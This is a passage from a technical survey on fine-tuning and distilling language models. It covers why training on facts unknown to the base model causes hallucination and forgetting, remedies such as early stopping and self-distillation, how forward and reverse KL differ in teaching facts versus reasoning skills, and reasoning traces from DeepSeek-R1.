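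A better base model requires a new pretraining run, which costs far more than the few hundred dollars spent on fine-tuning Vicuna. A small group cannot follow the advice to build a better base model, but it can download one when a large company releases it, as Meta did with LLaMA-2.

Studies of newer models mostly support the importance of the base model. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes training a 30-billion-parameter base model. Its developers fine-tuned it and three rivals, two from the Qwen family and one from Nvidia, on identical data. Their model ranked second to the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both before and after fine-tuning. But they warn that base scores do not reliably predict the ranking after further training, so they fine-tuned intermediate versions of their own model to judge its progress.

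Harada and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. This does not contradict the rise that Zheng and colleagues saw, because the full ShareGPT dataset is far larger than 20,000 examples. Harada and colleagues also compared 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities each model gave to the same test text. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data, though this comparison measures how similar the models are, not how well they perform.

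The benefit of fine-tuning also shrinks as base models improve. The mixture raised MMLU by 13.3 points for LLaMA-7B but only 0.5 for LLaMA-65B, and it lowered the larger model's BBH score by 3.7. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models have twenty tries at each problem. Instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model from 29% to 67% on 500 competition problems, but the 70-billion-parameter base model beat its tuned version on GSM8K by 95% to 92%. Allowing twenty tries favours base models that can solve a problem but do so unreliably, because they need only one correct answer.

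The base model still limits the student when the teacher is stronger. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a student trained on answers from Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, matched the length of its reasoning but not its performance. Harada and colleagues found that a dataset tended to help more when the base model already gave its text a high probability.

Training on text unlike the student's own can make the student worse. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers that expressed particular attitudes, such as concern for animals. The student lost accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 had rewritten the answers. It lost less when it had rewritten them itself, and about as little when a larger Qwen model had. Qwen3.5-4B was already an assistant,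 so it had more ability to lose than the base models of 2023. Gudibande and colleagues had raised a related concern that a student imitating a more knowledgeable teacher may learn to guess at facts.

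## Experiments on facts the student does not know

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) described the concern about guessing before the 2023 chat models, and for any model that learns by copying an expert. If the model knows less than the expert, it can match the expert's behaviour only by guessing the missing information and acting as confidently as if it had it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chat models in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg (2023) set it out in writing in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory, but not to summarising a supplied text or making up a story.

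### Two questions about Star Wars

Schulman's example, as the news site The Decoder reported it, uses two training questions. The answer to the first, the genre of Star Wars, is "Sci-Fi". This fact appears many times in the base model's pretraining data, so fine-tuning only teaches the model to give the answer when asked. The answer to the second, the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, is "Solo". If the film came out after the model's pretraining, the student can reduce its loss either by memorising this one title or by learning a general habit of naming a plausible film.

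Guessing a title gives the student a lower training loss than admitting ignorance. In a made-up example, the student finds four titles equally plausible for each question of this kind. If it gives each title a probability of 0.25, its loss on the title is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.20, each title also gets 0.20 and the loss rises to 1.61. The teacher knew the answers and never wrote "I don't know", so any probability the student gives to that reply increases the loss. On new questions of the same kind, the student will name a film every time and be wrong three times out of four.

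Goldberg points out that memorising the title would be harmless but of little use, because developers want the student to generalise. If it generalises from questions it could not answer, it learns to make things up. Conversely, where the teacher declined to answer, a student that could have answered correctly learns to decline. Goldberg applied the argument to open models trained on GPT outputs, and Schulman predicted that students trained like Alpaca would hallucinate more. Both recommended reinforcement learning, which scores the student's own answers and can therefore penalise wrong guesses.

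Readers of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's supervised models had hallucinated less than the base models. That comparison isn't relevant here, because it covered tasks in which the answer should come from a supplied text. Readers also objected that fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, so the student may simply learn that the film is called "Solo". Experiments are needed to tell whether it learns the fact or the habit of making up answers.

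### A controlled test

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They used short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave the model no documents to consult.

First they had to establish what the model already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token) and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

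| Category | Top answer correct | Sampled answers correct | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | sometimes | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | never | sometimes | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | never | never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

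The researchers fine-tuned the model for up to 50 epochs on sets of 6,142 questions, each with a different proportion of unknown facts. The training and test questions had no people, places or things in common, so the model could answer a test question only from what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. They did not try to separate facts the model had lost from facts it still stored but no longer retrieved.

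The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, its accuracy on held-out questions was highest when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest.

The next table compares models trained on a single category. "Early stopping" means keeping the version that did best on held-out questions, usually after five to ten epochs.

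| Training facts | Test accuracy, early stopping | Test accuracy, 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on unknown facts scored nearly 12 points lower at the end of training than at early stopping. By the end, it got more than two fifths of the questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning wrong. The training answers were all true, so false data did not cause these errors.

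Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results of all their mixtures with a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. For the half-and-half set, the line predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones ($k = 0.5$, $u = 0$), and 36.4% once it has learned everything ($k = u = 0.5$). The measured accuracies were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% at the end of training. The line is therefore about 2.4 points too low in both cases, but it predicts the size of the fall almost exactly.

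The model also got worse at kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are located can make it worse at naming a company's founder. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on seven such kinds of question, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds the model had trained on.

These results support only part of the conjecture. Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a student would make up answers about facts it doesn't know, but this experiment measures how many facts the student could no longer produce. All the models in the table had learned to answer every question, so none could decline.

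In a further experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half set and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". With early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model trained on the real answers. Changing the training replies removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lost seven right ones. Gekhman and colleagues also cite work by Kang and others, who found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

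The "I don't know" experiment also weakens Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning was enough here because the researchers had first measured what the model knew. That measurement took more than 15 million runs of the model, and someone who downloads a teacher's conversations has no labels showing what the student knows.

### Why new facts damage old ones

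In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to make confident false predictions about people they had never encountered, though these were less confident than their predictions about familiar people.

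The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred updates, the models had lost much of what they knew about the original people and had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such loss, so the loss came from the new people and not the extra training. PaLM 2-S, by contrast, lost most of its accuracy later, while learning the unknown facts. The two studies differ greatly in model size and data, which may explain the difference in timing.

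These models are transformer networks. Their attention layers move information between positions in the text, while their feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the loss of old facts in a toy network without attention, and concluded that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers.

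Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, put more weight on attention. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the birth year, death year, university and subject of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the training questions about one attribute concerned people it had not been taught about, its accuracy on that attribute for the people it had been taught about fell by more than half after only three epochs. Even a few unknown facts lowered accuracy substantially if the training data had no known facts of the same type, but the drop was much smaller if it did. The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

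In the damaged models, attention to the person's name had weakened. Adding a penalty for changes in attention reduced the damage, which suggests that these changes contribute to it. But on a set of real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the names fell further, so weaker attention cannot fully explain the damage.

Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts lowers accuracy on other tasks, especially similarly worded ones. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

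Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

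The researchers considered three explanations. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, as Schulman suggested. It may run out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts of both kinds. After a million of them, its accuracy on real facts had dropped by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most 4 points with the codes.

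If a habit of answering were the main cause, the codes should have done as much damage as the realistic names, because they trained the same habit. Limited capacity would also predict similar damage from both. Interference predicts the difference, and a further test supports it. The researchers made the names less realistic in steps by replacing parts of them with code, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind. The drop was 10.3 points for places with realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two intermediate kinds, and 2.1 for codes. The larger the drop, the more closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

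Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network as an associative memory. Each subject has a vector $k$, called its key, and each possible answer has a vector $u$. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new subject $n$ with the answer $a$. To a first approximation, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $o$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_y(o) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n,\; k_o\rangle$$

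where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. If "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model gives the wrong country for Milan. A random code has a key that overlaps less with Milan's, so learning its country does less damage.

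This account predicts which facts are affected more, but not by how much. The similarity to real cities was 0.71 for name-like places and 0.45 for codes, a ratio of about 1.6, while the drop in accuracy differed by a factor of five. The experiment also leaves the original conjecture partly open, because it counts old facts that the model can no longer produce but does not measure how often the model makes up answers about things it never learned, and a student could have both problems.

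### Remedies

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, avoids most of the damage because the model has learned few of the unknown facts by then. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, a model stopped early did about as well with the unknown facts in its training data as without them. They warn that early stopping may work less well for a dataset with many tasks, since each task may have its own best stopping point.

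Removing the unknown facts from the training data made long training almost harmless, but keeping only the facts that the model knows best gave worse results. A model trained on highly known facts answered 60.1% of the maybe-known test questions correctly, while one trained on maybe-known facts answered 69.9% and did just as well on the highly known ones.

In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained low-rank adapters for two newer models on maybe-known facts only, then sorted all the facts into categories again. Although the unknown facts were not in the training data, 3% of them for Qwen2-7B and 8% for LLaMA3-8B moved up to maybe or highly known. Of the highly known facts, 21% and 14% slipped to a lower category. Some of this movement is chance, because the categories depend on randomly chosen prompts. Still, a filter may discard some facts as unknown that the model has stored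 but rarely produces.

Mixing old facts into the new training data helped Zucchet and colleagues' models recover but did not prevent the initial loss. The order may matter. When Dang and colleagues added known facts to a dataset of unknown ones, putting the known facts at the end worked better than shuffling them in, even when they made up only 5% of the data. At 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone.

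**Self-distillation.** Early stopping and filtering protect old facts by keeping new ones out. Kaplan and colleagues wanted the model to learn the new facts as well. They trained it for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and used that copy as the teacher while the original continued training on everything. The loss combines the usual one with the forward KL from the frozen copy's predictions to the student's:

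$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The second term penalises the student for drifting from its earlier predictions. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the student learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. In 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy ended 2 to 3 points below that of a model trained only on known facts, versus 11 to 12 points below with ordinary fine-tuning.

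Limiting changes to the weights, with low-rank adapters (LoRA) or any of several penalties, left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. People who use LoRA to save memory therefore can't count on it to protect the student's knowledge.

**Freezing parameters.** Kaplan and colleagues also trained only some of the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
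|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Training only the attention layers still taught the model to answer in the right format, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. In the two larger models, however, this did not prevent the damage, so the researchers had to train only one type of matrix within the attention layers. Freezing works only to the extent that it stops the model from learning new facts, which is not a drawback for a developer who wants a teacher's manner and not its knowledge.

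### Long replies and the 2023 recipes

None of these studies sorted Vicuna's or Orca's training data by what the base model already knew, so the share of facts that were new to the model is uncertain. Most of the experiments used answers of a few words, in which the fact is nearly the whole target, whereas much of a long reply in Vicuna's training data is phrasing or facts that LLaMA probably knew. Gekhman and colleagues say that filtering out unknown facts still needs testing on long text, where it is harder to compare a model's answer with the correct one.

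It is also unclear whether Vicuna's three epochs were few enough to avoid the damage. PaLM 2-S did best after five to ten epochs, but Kaplan and colleagues' model began to lose facts after one or two, and Dang and colleagues found severe damage after three. A real teacher also makes mistakes, whereas the answers in these experiments were correct. Some of the drop in Natural Questions scores that Gudibande and colleagues observed could come from this kind of damage, in addition to the effect of longer answers.

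Two experiments are closer to imitation. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study that trained one student on text from a pretrained model and another on text from a version of that model that could look up documents. The second student was less factual, possibly because the retrieved documents introduced facts it did not know.

In the other, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca training examples. They used a larger model to find training examples that contained facts, turned these into short questions, and tested the student on a held-out set. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge for AlpacaEval.

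| Training | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

With standard fine-tuning, the student became a better assistant but lost some factual accuracy, which ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. The other two methods improved both scores. The AlpacaEval scores come from the fourth epoch and the factual scores from the end of training, so the two columns are not from exactly the same models. Alpaca's replies are much shorter than Vicuna's, and a test with short questions cannot measure how many false claims a student makes in a long answer.

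## Experiments that separate facts from reasoning skill

The experiments on unknown facts taught the student little besides facts. A teacher such as GPT-4 also shows how to work through a problem, and most tests measure factual knowledge and reasoning skill together. A student may answer more history questions correctly because it learned new dates, or because it got better at comparing dates it already knew. Tang and Yang separated these possibilities with an invented arithmetic in which they could choose each teacher's facts and skills.

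### Lookup tables and branching calculations

The arithmetic has 25 operations, each with a table of 100 single-digit entries, one for every pair of digits. Tang and Yang filled the tables at random, so a model cannot work out one entry from the others and has to memorise them all. The tables stand for factual knowledge. To combine two four-digit numbers, the model looks up each pair of digits separately. Under the first operation, 1234 and 5678 give 8495, because the table gives 8 for the pair 1 and 5, 4 for the pair 2 and 6, and so on.

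Skill is the ability to carry out several operations in the right order. With three operations, a calculation can be a chain or a tree:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a \circ_1 b)\circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

In a chain, each step uses the result just before it. In the tree, the model has to work out the second branch and then go back to the result of the first. The main tests use seven operations on eight numbers, and the model writes out every step.

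Tang and Yang first trained a student on 20 of the operations and on chains. It could solve almost no problems with the other five operations or with trees. They made four teachers from copies of this student. One learned the five new operations, one learned to solve trees with the old operations, one learned both, and one stayed unchanged. The three trained teachers scored between 98% and 100% on what they had learned.

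The researchers then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the original student, using on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The student wrote the calculations, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token. The table gives averages over four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

| Teacher | Test | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Trees of shapes absent from all training | 79.1% | 88.1% |
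| Facts | Single steps with new operations | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Facts | Chains of new operations | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Students of the unchanged teacher scored 0.7% on the trees and 0.03% on the single steps, so the gains came from what the other teachers had learned.

Too little practice is an unlikely reason for the poor result on facts. The five new tables have 500 entries, and each entry was used about 1,300 times on average in the training calculations. But the scoring makes the result look worse than it is, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If errors were spread evenly, a score of 13% would mean that the student got about 60% of the digits right, compared with 10% from guessing. In one published example, the student wrote 0135 where the right answer was 8135. The student had learned part of the tables, but too little to complete a chain, which needs 28 correct lookups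 in a row.

### Why the direction of KL matters

On two of the models, Tang and Yang varied the direction of KL and the source of the text separately. The table shows accuracy on single steps with new operations.

| Text written by | Direction of KL | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student | Forward | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher | Forward | 54.05% | 93.00% |

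Switching from reverse to forward KL multiplied the number of correct answers by three to five, while the source of the training text made almost no difference. For trees, the source of the text mattered more than the choice of KL. Qwen3-4B solved 76.8% of the unseen shapes with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL, but training on its own text with forward KL roughly doubled the probability it gave to a typical correct solution.

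A single token shows why forward KL is better at teaching facts. A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes a logit in proportion to the gradient of the loss. For token $k$, with teacher $q$ and student $p$, the gradients are

$$\text{forward: } p(k) - q(k) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(k)\left[\log\frac{p(k)}{q(k)} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

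Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with one other token taking the rest. The forward gradient is $0.001 - 0.9 = -0.899$. The reverse KL is about 2.29, so the reverse gradient is

$$0.001 \times (-6.80 - 2.29) \approx -0.009$$

A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. Both losses push the student towards the right answer, but reverse KL pushes about a hundred times more weakly because the student's own tiny probability multiplies the whole expression. The difference disappears as the student comes to find the right token more likely:

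| Student's probability for the right token | Forward gradient | Reverse gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.899 | −0.009 |
| 0.01 | −0.890 | −0.067 |
| 0.1 | −0.800 | −0.396 |
| 0.5 | −0.400 | −0.549 |

An unfamiliar name or date usually belongs in the top rows, while the next step of a familiar kind of calculation may belong in the bottom rows, where reverse KL works at least as well. Adam rescales gradients, so it would cancel a reduction in gradient size that affected every token equally, but it cannot do so when the tokens for unknown facts have weak gradients and other tokens in the same batch have strong ones.

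This explanation fits names and dates better than it fits the experiment. A student that guesses among ten digits gives the right one a probability of about 0.1, and at that probability the reverse gradient is still half as large as the forward gradient. Weak gradients may therefore be only part of the reason for the gap.

The amount of training could also be part of the explanation. In theory, both directions of KL divergence lead to the same student, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that this requires a student with enough capacity and training that finds the exact optimum. Tang and Yang's students had the capacity, since their teachers had the same architecture. But Tang and Yang distilled them with a learning rate of 3e-6, about a thirtieth of the rate used to train the teachers. A higher rate or a longer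 run might have taught the students more facts with either loss. Tang and Yang also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

Reverse KL sometimes works better than forward KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points compared with forward KL, but the advantage disappeared when the student had three to five tries at each problem, because reverse KL had made its answers less varied. Piskorz and colleagues had found forward KL at least as accurate on their reasoning tasks, so which direction works better for reasoning seems to depend on the models and settings.

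Mixed losses may avoid the choice. Tang and Yang tried ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3% on the new facts and 86.4% on the unseen trees, about ten points better than forward KL on both. Two other mixtures left factual accuracy below 14%, so including some forward KL does not by itself ensure that the model learns the facts.

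### Recent facts and competition mathematics

Tang and Yang repeated the comparison with real questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on general instructions to make the student, then trained two teachers from it. The knowledge teacher learned the answers to 809 questions about facts from 2026, too recent to be in the base model's pretraining data. The reasoning teacher learned from worked solutions to competition problems. Distillation again used reverse KL and text written by the student.

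| Model | 809 recent facts | 201 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Knowledge teacher | 84.55% | 13.93% |
| Reasoning teacher | 12.24% | 43.78% |
| Student of the knowledge teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Student of the reasoning teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |

The student was trained on the same 809 factual questions used in the test, with a teacher that answered most of them correctly, but it got 13 fewer right after training than before.

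The gain in mathematics is less certain. The student solved 13 more problems out of 201, which is a quarter of the gap between student and teacher. Some of that gain could be chance, since the student taught by the knowledge teacher also solved four more problems, although that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student had been at the start. Tang and Yang did not try forward KL on the recent facts, so their evidence that forward KL helps comes only from the invented arithmetic.

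Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used on-policy distillation to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct real facts from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which the model could not have seen. The teacher was the same model with an article and a correct answer in its prompt, while the student saw only the question. The student then answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. It also answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, compared with 80%. The researchers derive their method from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice, which fits Tang and Yang's finding.

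Other studies question whether on-policy distillation teaches new reasoning skills. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) covers 27 combinations of training route, student size and test. In all 27, the distilled student solved fewer problems on a single try than the original student solved at least once over many tries. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that distilled students were clearly ahead on competition problems on a single try, but the original student caught up as the number of tries grew into the hundreds. Distillation made the students more reliable on problems they could already solve.

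*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that distillation from a suitable teacher worked even on training problems that the teacher always got wrong, so the students cannot have been learning correct solutions. The paper proposes that they learned where in a solution to be certain and where to keep several options open.

On the invented arithmetic, by contrast, the skill teacher gave Qwen3-4B an ability it had almost entirely lacked. Before distillation, the model solved only 1.45% of trees even with 32 tries. Tang and Yang report only single tries on the real mathematics problems, so the 6.5-point gain there may reflect more reliable use of skills the model already had.

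### When the teacher is unsure of the missing facts

Tang and Yang's teachers had memorised the new facts almost perfectly. In practice, a teacher's confidence varies from fact to fact. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, studied how this variation affects a student that has already learned a good deal.

Their student was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters that had been through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They continued its training on 60 billion tokens of selected web pages, reference works, mathematics and instructions. This stage, called mid-training, comes between pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant. The loss combined ordinary next-token prediction on the real text with the KL between student and teacher:

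$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The table shows the results with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$). Each figure averages the published scores for several tests. Factual recall covers open questions, and the last column covers multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU. The last row shows He and colleagues' remedy.

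| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 10.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
| Real text only | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| With forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| With reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

Distillation improved the student's reasoning by at least ten points. The student also learned some facts, but fewer than it would have from the same text without a teacher. This happened with both directions of KL divergence and all three teacher sizes, though the differences in recall were only one or two points. Multiple-choice scores rose at the same time, so a researcher who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that distillation taught the student more facts.

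When He and colleagues trained a student from random weights on the same data mixture, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and recall, so the difference came from what the student already knew, not from the training data.

The facts were sorted into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of each answer, which is low when the teacher strongly favours one token. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% where it was least certain. The facts the student had not learned were therefore mostly ones that the teacher could not teach well.

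Ordinary training on real text pushes the probability of the right token towards 1, whereas forward KL pushes it only towards the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives the right answer 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1, the gradient is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$ on real text but $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ with forward KL. If the student's probability rises above 0.3, forward KL pushes it back down. He and colleagues found that, for the facts the teacher was least sure of, the combined loss had about half the gradient of ordinary training. The real text contributes that half by itself, so the teacher was adding almost nothing.

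On mathematics and instructions, by contrast, the teacher was usually confident, and its top prediction matched the real text more often when its entropy was low.

Switch Distillation, the remedy from He and colleagues, uses the teacher only where it is confident. The method computes the teacher's entropy at every token in a batch, then applies the reverse KL loss to the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy and ordinary next-token prediction on the real text to the other 80%. It averages the loss separately for each group, so each confident token has about four times the weight of an ordinary one.

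Among the distillation methods, this one gave the largest gain in reasoning and the smallest loss of recall. Both parts of the design contribute to the reasoning gain. Choosing the tokens at random lowered the reasoning score by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8. Weighting all tokens equally lowered reasoning by 5.4 points but raised recall by about 1, so the method still trades some recall for reasoning.

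After He and colleagues turned the models into assistants, the one trained with Switch Distillation scored 50.6 on reasoning and 28.2 on recall, compared with 38.5 and 27.5 for the one trained on real text alone. The Switch Distillation model led in recall because the other model lost more facts during this last stage. He and colleagues repeated the main comparison with the smaller SmolLM2 models and found the same pattern, though the results were noisier.

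### Consequences for Vicuna and Orca

Both studies gave the student the teacher's probabilities, whereas Vicuna and Orca were trained only on text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is equivalent, on average, to minimizing forward KL, so the weak signal of reverse KL cannot explain why imitation models do poorly on factual tests.

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct text can teach facts. Tang and Yang's teacher models learned the five new tables and most of the 809 recent answers this way. The teacher that learned both the tables and the trees scored at least 98% on each, so learning the skill did not prevent it from learning the facts.

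The training data sets a stricter limit on the facts a student can learn. If no reply in the dataset mentions a company's founder, no token in the loss depends on the founder's name, so training doesn't push the student towards the right answer. Training may still change what the student says about the company, but only as a side effect. The same limit applies to the 6,000 targeted examples that Gudibande and colleagues used to raise scores on Natural Questions.

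A student with access to the teacher's probabilities can sometimes get around this limit. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a GPT-2 model memorise 6,000 random sequences of numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. They then trained a second GPT-2 on the first one's probabilities for 80% of the sequences. It correctly labelled 65.2% of the sequences it had never seen, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The teacher's small probabilities for wrong labels carried information about the other sequences it had memorised, though the researchers had to flatten the probabilities to make these small differences count. In their other experiments, the effect faded as the targets came closer to a single certain answer, which is all a student gets when it trains on text.

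A single mention of a fact may not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna for only three epochs, whereas Tang and Yang trained their student models on each table entry more than a thousand times. Varied wording seems to help too. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained their model on the articles about natural disasters, it answered only 9% of the questions fully correctly. The 80% came from training on questions and answers about the same articles, which contained about five times as much text as the articles did.

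Text also omits the teacher's uncertainty. If ChatGPT gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, about seven in ten sampled replies will contain a wrong answer, and the student learns each of them as if it were correct. Text may be good enough where the teacher is confident. He et al. tested a variant of Switch Distillation that replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely token. Recall rose by 1.3 points, to slightly above the level reached by training on real text. Reasoning fell by 6.4 points but stayed well above the real-text level. However, this variant used the teacher's choices only for the fifth of tokens where the teacher was most confident, and real text for the rest, whereas Vicuna and Orca took every token of a reply from the teacher.

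Training data needs to cover less of a skill than of a set of facts, because one worked example can help with many other problems. Tang and Yang's skill teachers were trained on 128 tree shapes, again by ordinary fine-tuning on text, and then solved at least 98% of calculations with 128 other shapes. No amount of training on 20 of the tables could have taught them the contents of the other five.

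## Studies of small models trained on reasoning traces

Orca's teachers wrote explanations that lead fairly directly to an answer. Newer reasoning models first write a trace that is closer to scratch work, often thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check the result and sometimes start again. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives both kinds of solution to the same problem, finding the sum of the odd divisors of 60. The short solution factorises 60, drops the factors of 2 and adds the divisors of 15 to get 24. The long one lists all twelve divisors, adds the four odd ones, then confirms the sum by calculating (1 + 3)(1 + 5).

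Training on the long version of a reasoning trace teaches the student model to predict the checking steps as well as the solution, with the same masked loss as before. The model may learn to check its work, or only to write sentences that look like checking.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The traces of DeepSeek-R1 came from reinforcement learning. For an early version, R1-Zero, the developers rewarded a correct final answer and the required layout, and left the reasoning itself unconstrained. The model made 16 attempts at each question. The reward $r_i$ of each attempt was then compared with the others:

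$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

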